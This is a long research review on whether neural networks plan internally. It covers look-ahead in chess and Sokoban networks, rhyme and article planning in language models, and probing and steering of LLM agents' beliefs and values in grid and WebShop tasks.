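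In the tenth layer, patching the follow-up's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability, so a drop of 1.88 would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The first move's destination and the altered square also matter at some layers, as they would in any network. Among the other 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

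One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the follow-up move's destination back to the first move's destination. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single number connecting these two squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

The network also seems to compute what the follow-up would achieve. Some of its attention heads connect squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops or rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, the researchers blocked information leaving the follow-up's destination square in the heads for the piece that would move there. The log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This is some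 of the best evidence outside Sokoban that a network predicts the consequences of a later move.

Finally, a probe identified the follow-up move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. These figures cover only puzzles that the network solves and that have one best line, so they are weak evidence about ordinary positions.

### More moves and more than one line

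Jenner and colleagues examined a single line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles where the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Patching the destination square of the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network represents both lines and a setback to one helps the other.

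Cruz also studied later moves. In most types of puzzle, patching the destination of the player's third move affected the choice of the first. A probe for the player's fourth move, the seventh counting both sides, was much less accurate, though still better than one on an untrained network. The head that Jenner and colleagues found in the twelfth layer also helps with these later moves.

But the head's importance depends heavily on the kind of position. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if checkmate follows. If the network had a planner that could handle any position, the head's importance should vary less. The network may instead have learned common tactical patterns that it can apply at several points in a line. Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

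### The right move, found and then dropped

The network may find a good line but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to its intermediate layers to show which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not.

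They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles. Patching, attention and probes gave results similar to those on solved puzzles, although the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The best probe identified the follow-up in 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones. The look-ahead therefore seems to work, and something later in the network overrides it.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which would serve it well in most positions. To test this, they steered the activations at a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

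This result is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the edit did more than recover answers the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices work unusually often in puzzles, so a bolder network should do better on them for several reasons. The edit let the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 it had previously solved.

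The training objective does not seem to be at fault. Training teaches the network to imitate the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. So the network has the ability and an appropriate objective but still chooses the wrong action. Someone who read only its look-ahead would mispredict its move.

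### A forager whose future position is readable

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in a more open-ended setting than chess puzzles, which have a best answer and a fully visible board. The environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid of which the agent sees only a 9-by-11 window. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out in one place after another, so the agent does best if it remembers several patches and returns to them.

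The agent is a model-free recurrent network with 512 units. In a new world, it first makes loops outward from its starting point and later travels more directly between patches it has already found. It tends to choose patches it visited recently and where it saw more food, and it avoids those where it met more predators.

The researchers trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's position at other times from its current activations. The decoder beat a baseline based on how far the agent typically moves up to 50 to 100 steps into the future. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in an article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe this as "high accuracy" and a strong indicator of planning. The original paper reports only that the decoder did better than chance.

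Even the more modest result has another explanation. An agent with regular habits is predictable from where it is now. An agent at the eastern edge of the world, for example, will probably go west over its next fifty steps. The network might therefore represent only the agent's present position, and the decoder could learn the habits. In fact, the researchers had trained the network to report its position relative to the start, and without this objective the decoder did no better than chance. The units that carried information about past and future positions only partly overlapped, though, which is harder to explain if both come from the present position. But nobody changed the activations to see whether the agent would go somewhere else, so the evidence of a plan is much weaker in ForageWorld than in Sokoban or chess.

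### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token, so it might not learn to prepare for later ones. Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of whether it does, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before, and a poet who ignores this until the last word may find that no word both rhymes and makes sense.

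In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Candidate end words, including "rabbit", were active inside the model before it wrote any of the second line. When the researchers changed which end word was active, the model wrote a different line that led up to the new word.

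The change to the whole line matters because, if the edit had affected only the last word, the model might have written the line without regard to its ending and then inserted a word that rhymed.

### Why reading a future word does not prove a plan

Before this experiment, researchers mostly looked for planning in text by training a probe to predict a later word or topic from the model's current activations. Some treated success as evidence of a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a probe can often predict later text that the model has not planned. For example, if a model has learned to write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict the number five steps ahead, even though the model only has to add two at each step.

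A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use, as some Sokoban probes did. This is more likely with text, because each token's activations collect information from all the tokens before it. Activations near a rhyming word tend to contain information about that word's sound, whether or not later computation uses it from that position.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it passes two causal tests. The model shows *forward planning* if its representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later, and not merely as the next token. It shows *backward planning* if that representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

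They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." A model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" has not shaped the words before it.

### How "accountant" produces "an"

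English articles provide a simple test case in which an earlier word has to depend on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". If the next word were "bookkeeper", the article would be "a".

They gave 458 such descriptions of professions and objects to five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Only 105 of the answers need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, and the researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest never wrote "an", the next two sometimes did, and the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

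To see how the models did this, Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders*. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate one of these blocks using a much larger set of *features*, few of which are active at once. It takes the block's input *h* and computes

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

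block's output ≈ *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

where *z* lists how active each feature is, *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the words it makes more or less likely.

They can then draw a *feature circuit*, a diagram of how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the probability of each output. The calculation holds the model's attention fixed, so a circuit shows what passes between features but not why the model attended to one word rather than another.

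In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for this sentence, the words about financial records activate features for "accountant", which activate features that promote words beginning with "acc". Both groups feed into features that promote "an". The model writes "an" because it has already selected the noun "accountant".

Interventions confirmed this. When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word in cases the models had got right, the models became worse at writing "an". In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made the models much better at writing "an", while boosting random features didn't help. Switching off or boosting the planned-word features had little effect on "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the plan is needed mainly to override it.

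The planning features for "accountant" must make "an" more likely mostly through intermediate steps, such as the features that promote "an", rather than through a direct association between the two words. The researchers tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the other features at their original values. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change.

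Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a task in which this is less plausible. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to work out that one dog remains before it can choose "is" over "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but sometimes produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The larger models used similar planning features in this task. A Spanish version, in which the article has to match the noun's gender, was less successful.

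The boosting experiment also suggests that the middle-sized models fail because their signal for the planned word is sometimes too weak, as with the fading routes in Sokoban. These models have features for the planned word, but far fewer of them are active when the model gets "an" wrong than when it gets it right.

These results satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the plan is a single word, and it changes only the word immediately before it.

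### Couplets with little preparation

Writing a couplet requires looking further ahead, since the end word may be eight or ten tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines and asked them to write the second. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

It used less foresight than Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit shows little sign of the rhyme while the model writes the first half of this second line. Towards the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending in poetry become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its "-ayed" sound, which leads to "laid".

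To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the model rhymed only 60% of the time without intervention.

If the model plans backward from its rhyme, the words it writes while steered towards a new sound should make that sound easier to reach. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from each steered line and from the original line, and asked the model to complete both while steering it towards the new sound. It reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. When they stopped steering, it could still finish the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering changed the wording of the lines, but the changes did little to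 prepare for the new rhyme.

The larger models show hints of planning a phrase of a few words, but not a whole line. A few of their circuits contained features for a specific end word, such as "night", before the model wrote "in the night". When researchers activated features of this kind while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models built a suitable phrase around the word more often than the smaller ones, though few of their outputs contained the word, adapted to it and also made sense.

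### Where the rhyme is held

Lindsey and colleagues found the candidate end words at the line break, before the second line begins. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) checked whether other models also use information at this position. They tested 14 models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. Probes at the line break did well in the largest models of all three families. These probes also beat those at the first word of the new line, by a margin that tended to grow with model size. In ordinary prose, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. By the decoding standard, all the largest models plan their rhymes at the line break.

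Ma and Rui then used activation patching on pairs of first lines with similar meanings but different sounds, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They patched the activations at either the rhyming word or the line break and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table gives the results for some of the larger models with every layer patched at once.

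| Model | Patched at the rhyming word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model uses what is stored at the line break. In its early layers the rhyming word controls the rhyme, and around layer 30 control passes to the line break. Ma and Rui traced this transfer largely to five attention heads. When they replaced only what these heads copied from the rhyming word, the rhyme switched 57% of the time, close to the 63% from replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

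In the other models, the information that the probes found at the line break was an unused copy. These models seem to attend to the earlier rhyming word when they produce the rhyme, which requires no plan. The patching figures come from only five pairs of lines, but the difference between 67% and almost zero is too large for the small sample to matter much.

Even the Gemma result does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's full definition. Ma and Rui measured which sound the line ended with, but not whether the earlier words prepared for it. They showed that the line break influences a later rhyme, which is forward planning for a sound.

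The two studies also give mixed evidence that planning emerges with scale. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at choosing articles and at rhyming. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not use the line break, while a smaller Gemma model did, so size is evidently not enough. Nobody has identified why the Gemma model differs.

### How far ahead, and how many continuations

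In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach that doesn't depend on rhymes. They asked how far ahead a model's activations carry information (its "planning horizon") and whether they also carry information about valid continuations that the model doesn't write ("branch awareness").

They avoided probes, because a probe can add computation of its own. They trained a separate network to compress each group of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then measured how much the codes for two groups have in common. The measure is mutual information:

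*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum covers every pair of codes *a* and *b*, and *p* is how often a code or pair occurs. Suppose there are two equally common codes. The mutual information is 1 bit if the code before the model starts writing always matches the code five tokens later, because each then determines the other. It is 0 if the codes at those two positions are unrelated.

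They applied this to an artificial grammar, a path-finding task and natural text. When the task required a long horizon, activations from before the model's first output token carried information about tokens well beyond the next one, but when only local syntax mattered, the information was mostly about the next token. Training a model to predict several tokens instead of one made it only modestly less short-sighted. The activations also contained information about correct answers the model did not give, and the amount varied with the task's difficulty and the model's quality.

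This resembles the two lines of play in Cruz's chess puzzles, but the evidence is of a different kind. Cruz intervened on one line, and the network's choice moved towards the other. Mutual information is symmetric and involves no intervention, so it cannot show that the early activations cause the later text or that the model weighs the alternatives. If a question largely determines its answer, activations from before and during the answer will share information anyway. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure only to compare cases within the same experiment, not as a direct measure of planning.

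### Choosing words and planning actions

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires a model to predict the consequences of its plans, but Hanna and Ameisen's doesn't. In backward planning, the earlier words only have to fit the later one.

The difference reflects the two kinds of task. A chess player's next position depends partly on the opponent's move, and a Sokoban agent has to know where a box will end up. When a language model writes a couplet, the text changes only when the model adds a word. To choose "an" before a planned "accountant", it needs a rule of grammar but no forecast of how anything will respond.

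Backward planning in text resembles the way the Sokoban network extends routes back from a target, but the Sokoban network also abandons a route that runs into a wall. A model that dropped an end word because it couldn't find a good line leading to it would be closer to evaluating a plan, but none of these text experiments shows this.

An agent's plan also has to handle unexpected observations. A model writing a couplet gets no new outside information until it finishes, whereas a model navigating a grid or using a shopping site gets a new observation after each action and may have to revise its plan. A planned end word that stays active for ten tokens is therefore weak evidence that an agent's plan would persist through new observations or change sensibly in response to them.

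Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training may also affect how much language models plan. In pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that somebody else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still go on to predict "accountant". A Sokoban agent, by contrast, must play the rest of the level from the position its bad push created. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that continue from their own mistakes, as models do in some forms of reinforcement learning, but they did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, couplets may be a poor guide to how much language-model agents plan internally.

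## Does a failing language-model agent lack the right information or fail to use it?

At each turn, a language-model agent reads a description of its situation, sometimes writes out its reasoning, and then writes an action such as "UP" or "click[buy now]". A bad action can have at least three causes. The agent may have a wrong picture of the situation, for example about where a wall is. It may have the right picture but misjudge which option is best. Or it may judge the options correctly and still write a different action.

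*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides decisions into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. The repair also depends on the failure. A clearer description of the grid may help an agent that has misread it, but not one that fails to use what it has read. If an agent already has the right answer, an edit might get the agent to use it without teaching the model anything new.

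### A blurred map

Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up useless keys, represented its surroundings incorrectly. The model navigated grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and each prompt contained the entire grid as text. The researchers took activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and trained probes on them to identify what was on each square.

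On 11×11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7% (around 70% overall). The map therefore seems to be present in a form that a linear probe can't decode, but a more powerful probe can also compute more of the map itself rather than decode it.

The decoded maps were blurry and often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, but the best guess for each was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. Walls were harder to recover than the agent or the goal.

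Arghal and colleagues then worked out the shortest routes on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lie on a shortest route, so a move that is wrong on the true grid has a fair chance of being right on a map that puts the goal elsewhere. The reverse comparison also weakens the conclusion. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid at size 7×7, and 61.1% at 15×15. If the agent were following the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid. At 7×7 they fit the decoded map worse (90.1% against 97.3%), and at 15×15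 the two were almost equal. On small grids, at least, the agent seems to have more information about its surroundings than the probe can recover.

### Plans of a few moves

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations. Their decoder predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier predictions.

The best decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Longer plans were much harder to decode. From activations recorded before reasoning, the decoder got the next five moves all right in 7.3% of cases and the next seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue straight for several squares. In Sokoban, by contrast, a probe could predict a box's direction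 fifty steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

Reasoning seems to shift what the activations encode from the layout of the grid towards the next move. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% as the next move became easier to decode. The agent could still attend to the grid in its prompt, so it hadn't necessarily lost the information about the layout.

By the end of the model's reasoning, its choice of action is almost settled, yet the decoder predicted that action correctly only 66.5% of the time. A probe's failure to decode information is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks it.

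### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, tried to measure how much of a mistake comes from each cause. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door. A probe estimated the probability the agent assigned to each possible state. The researchers also used the agent's moves to infer the value it assigned to each state.

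Let *g*(*s*, *a*) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and let E be the average over the states that the agent considers possible. The expected loss from the chosen action is the sum of two parts:

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max over *a*′ of *g*(*s*, *a*′)] − max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)]

*R*, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not choosing the action that is best given the agent's own belief. *I* is the loss from not knowing the true state.

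Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be on square A or square B. From A, going up is worth 10, right 7 and left 1. From B, going up is worth 2, right 7 and left 1. Going right has the best average, 7. If the agent goes left instead, *R* is 7 − 1 = 6. An agent that knew its square would go up from A and right from B, for an average of 8.5, so *I* is 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. The total loss is 7.5, and 6 of that comes from ignoring its belief.

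Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average *R* from 0.467 to 0.268, while *I* rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The agent's moves fitted its decoded belief better after reasoning, even though that belief had become vaguer.

This result depends on a weak model of the agent's values. In unfamiliar states, the model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before the agent reasoned and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers fitted the values to the agent's own moves, so a better fit would itself tend to make *R* smaller, and the agent may not have started acting any more consistently with its beliefs.

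More direct evidence came from asking the agent simple questions about the grid at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers about the current state changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of these cases. In three other cases, the agent walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. The agent may answer questions using information it didn't use to choose its move, but these failures were clearly not due to missing information.

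### The right value and the wrong move

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that choose badly have still evaluated their options correctly. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in two environments.

In one task, the agent moves through a 5×5 grid and sees only the four neighbouring squares. The prompt lists every free square and obstacle found so far, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. It has 24 steps to reach the goal. The smaller Qwen model succeeded on only 12.6% of 1,400 maps, and on 81.2% it went back and forth between the same actions at least once. The other two models succeeded on 55% and 58%.

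The agents represented the grid well. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token correctly recovered the known contents of all 25 squares in 72% to 80% of cases.

Luo and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read the value of each move, which they defined as

*V*(*s*, *a*) = −*d*(*s*ₐ, goal)

where *s*ₐ is the square the move leads to and *d* is the shortest distance from there to the goal on the map known so far, with unseen squares counted as free. A good move leaves a short distance and so has a high value.

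The other environment was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent searches for a product that matches an instruction, such as a streaming media player under $340. The reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well its purchase matches the instruction. No formula gives the value of clicking on a product, so the researchers estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each click and averaging the rewards. Their probe compared two products and predicted which had the higher average.

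They call it *value-policy dissociation* when the readout is right and the agent's action is wrong. The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only action right | Only readout right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
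| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the readout was right in at least 97.9% of states for every model, so it had to be right in nearly all the states where the agent was wrong. The figures of 34.2% to 58.3% therefore mostly measure how often the agents erred.

The WebShop results are more informative. The agents chose the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, while the readout was right 80% to 84% of the time. For both Qwen models, the readout was about equally accurate whether the agent chose well or badly. If the agents had chosen by the values the probe decoded, the readout should have been wrong more often when the agent chose badly. Either the agents had these values and didn't use them, or the probe computed something that the agents hadn't.

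### Did the agent know, or did the probe work it out?

Luo and colleagues trained their probes on correct answers, so the probes learned to use whatever in the activations best predicted those answers. The activations contain a detailed record of the prompt, and in the grid the prompt contains everything needed to find the best move. A probe could combine this information into a value that the model never computes.

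Okcu and colleagues trained a model to predict an agent's moves in a four-room grid from the agent's activations, and it was right 45.4% of the time. When they used the best moves according to A\* as the training labels instead, and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The agent's activations may have contained information about the best moves that it didn't use. But A\*'s moves also follow a fixed rule, which makes them easier to learn than the moves of an agent that acts partly at random.

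Barez and colleagues describe checking a probe by training another of the same kind on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real probe. A small difference means the probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Bush and colleagues used another check in Sokoban, training the same kind of probe on the input instead of the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) treats this comparison as part of what it means to find a representation of the future, because a deterministic model's input determines everything in its activations.

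Luo and colleagues report neither check in their paper or its appendix. They compare the grid probe with a rule that moves towards the goal and ignores obstacles, and the WebShop probe with a rule that matches words in the instruction to words in the product's description. Both rules are fixed, so beating them doesn't show that the model has computed anything the probe couldn't compute from the prompt alone.

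In the appendix, a linear probe could estimate the distance to the goal from every square on the grid, using a single token's activations. It remained fairly accurate for squares where a known obstacle forces a detour. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it can't search for a route around an obstacle. The network must have done some of the work of finding one, though not necessarily to compare its moves.

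In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play games against opponents whose strategy they had to infer from past moves. Linear probes could read the opponent's strategy, the type of opponent and the game's equilibrium from the models' activations. For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear predictor on the information in the prompt. This predictor was near chance for the type and the equilibrium, so the models must have done substantial computation to represent them. It was nearly as accurate as the probe for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves.

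Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games by choosing the best response to the strategy the probe decoded. This shows that the models played badly given what they had seen. But the strategy is the one quantity the comparison predictor could recover almost as well from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the models had worked out something useful and then ignored it.

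There is therefore good evidence that these agents often fail to use information they have been given, and weaker evidence that they fail to use a judgement they have already made. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some independent evidence that models form such judgements. It identifies a small set of neurons that carry value information and reports that interventions link them specifically to reward. To show that an agent's actions could depend on a value it represents, researchers have to change that value and check whether the action changes as well.

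### Natural Value Transport

Luo and colleagues tried to change a value by steering along the probe's own direction, but this had little effect on what the agents preferred to do. They calculated the smallest change to the activations that would alter the probe's readout by a chosen amount, a method similar to the one Taufeeque and colleagues used in Sokoban.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), starts from how activations differ when values differ. In the grid, the researchers made pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. For each pair *i* they recorded the change in the four decoded distances, Δ*v*ᵢ, and the change in the activations, Δ*h*ᵢ. In WebShop they used the differences between two products on the same page. They then found the matrix *B* that best predicts the second change from the first, by minimising

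Σ *w*ᵢ |Δ*h*ᵢ − *B*Δ*v*ᵢ|² + λ|*B*|²

where *w*ᵢ is the weight given to each pair and λ discourages large entries in *B*. To change the values by δ*v*, they add *B*δ*v* to the activations, multiplied by a strength α.

Suppose the agent is about to go up but the readout ranks right as the best move. With the moves ordered up, right, down, left, the researchers set δ*v* = (½, −½, 0, 0) to specify a longer distance after going up and a shorter one after going right. *B* converts δ*v* into a change in thousands of activations.

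*B* predicts activations from values, the reverse of what a probe does. The difference matters because a probe may rely on activations that vary with the value but don't affect the agent's choice, as in Sokoban. NVT changes all the activations that naturally vary with the value, including any that affect the choice.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the log probability of the readout's top-ranked action rose, relative to the alternative, as they increased α. NVT had a fairly consistent effect in the later layers of all three models. When they enlarged the probe edit to the same size as NVT's, it worked in some layers but followed no consistent pattern across tasks. Neither random edits of that size nor a version of NVT with its learned correspondence scrambled reproduced NVT's effect, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

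It is less certain whether NVT changes the agent's values. Its training pairs in the grid differ in whether a square is blocked, so the edit may make the network register an obstacle that isn't there. The agent could then be acting on a false belief about its surroundings, as with the mouse and the cheese. According to the appendix, more than value may change between the two prompts.

### Steering whole episodes

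Luo and colleagues then combined the two tools into a controller. At each decision, the probe identified the best action and NVT pushed the agent towards it. They tested the controller on 100 new grid maps and on WebShop tasks in which the agent had to choose between products.

| Environment and model | Success rate or mean reward | Runs with a loop | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 0.14 → 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
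| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 → 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 0.59 → 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

Every result improved, but some of the grid gains are small. Six or nine extra maps out of 100 could partly be luck.

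The largest gain on the grid maps, from 14 solved to 30, also shows that steering gave only limited control. The steered agent still failed on 70 maps, even though the readout for that model found the best move in about 98% of states and an agent that followed it would probably solve most maps.

Steering may not account for all of the 16 extra maps. When the steered agent chose a move into a known obstacle or off the board, the researchers replaced it with the highest-scoring valid move. They don't say whether they did the same for the unsteered agent. If they didn't, this rule could explain part of the gain. They also tested the random and scrambled edits only on single decisions, not on whole episodes, where almost any disturbance might help an agent that gets stuck in a loop on 85% of maps.

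In WebShop, the 32-billion-parameter model improved most. Without steering, it completed a purchase in only 51.5% of all tasks, and a run without a purchase scores zero. Many of its failures therefore came from not buying anything rather than from choosing the wrong product, and steering may have helped partly by making it choose sooner. Its rate of invalid actions also fell from 9.7% to 6.2%.

### Why readable information may not control the action

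Other attempts to steer language models using information that probes can decode have had mixed results. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the best action. They patched activations from one grid into the other, one layer at a time, at the tokens describing the grid and at the chat-template tokens their probes had used. The agent's action did not change in any of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action, did change the action, but this is close to giving the model a different grid.

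Okcu and colleagues edited the model's activations at about the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. Steering towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens in a layer raised this to at most 20.8%. The agent was much more sensitive to changes in the reasoning text. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that its second-choice action was correct, it switched to that action at least 90% of the time, unless it was already more than 95% confident in its first choice.

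This difference may arise partly because a language model can attend to every earlier token as it writes its action. After an edit to a few tokens, it can still read the original description and most of the reasoning. The Sokoban network could similarly restore an edited copy of its plan from the original.

Sobotka and colleagues had more success steering with their probes' weights. In simple two-player games, this moved the models' choices towards the intended strategy in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a version of poker, the result for GPT-OSS-20B was about chance.

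The gap between reading information from a model's activations and controlling its behaviour also appears when the model answers a single question. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller Qwen model 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. The model caught only 45% of the hazards, although a probe on its activations could rank a hazardous message above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The best steering method corrected 24% of the missed hazards but made the model miss 6% of those it had caught.

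The probe's score may overstate how much information the model had about hazards. A physician wrote half of the messages and the other half came from real patients, but 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician's half. A probe that detected only which half a message came from would rank a hazard higher than a non-hazard about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of the apparent gap between knowledge and action could therefore exist because the probe detected writing style rather than emergencies.

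### Web page elements that do not exist

Steering along a probe's direction can work well, as a study of a more realistic failure shows. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on live websites. The prompt listed the actions available on the page at each step, but the model chose an action that wasn't on the list in 32.6% of 2,071 steps. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked "Shop".

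The information the model needed was in the prompt, but the model seems to have committed to a strategy, such as searching, that the page didn't support. A linear probe applied at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could partly predict these failures. Given one step that would go wrong and one that wouldn't, the probe rated the first as more likely to fail 80% of the time. It may have been detecting the model's commitment to a strategy, or just a type of page on which the model often fails.

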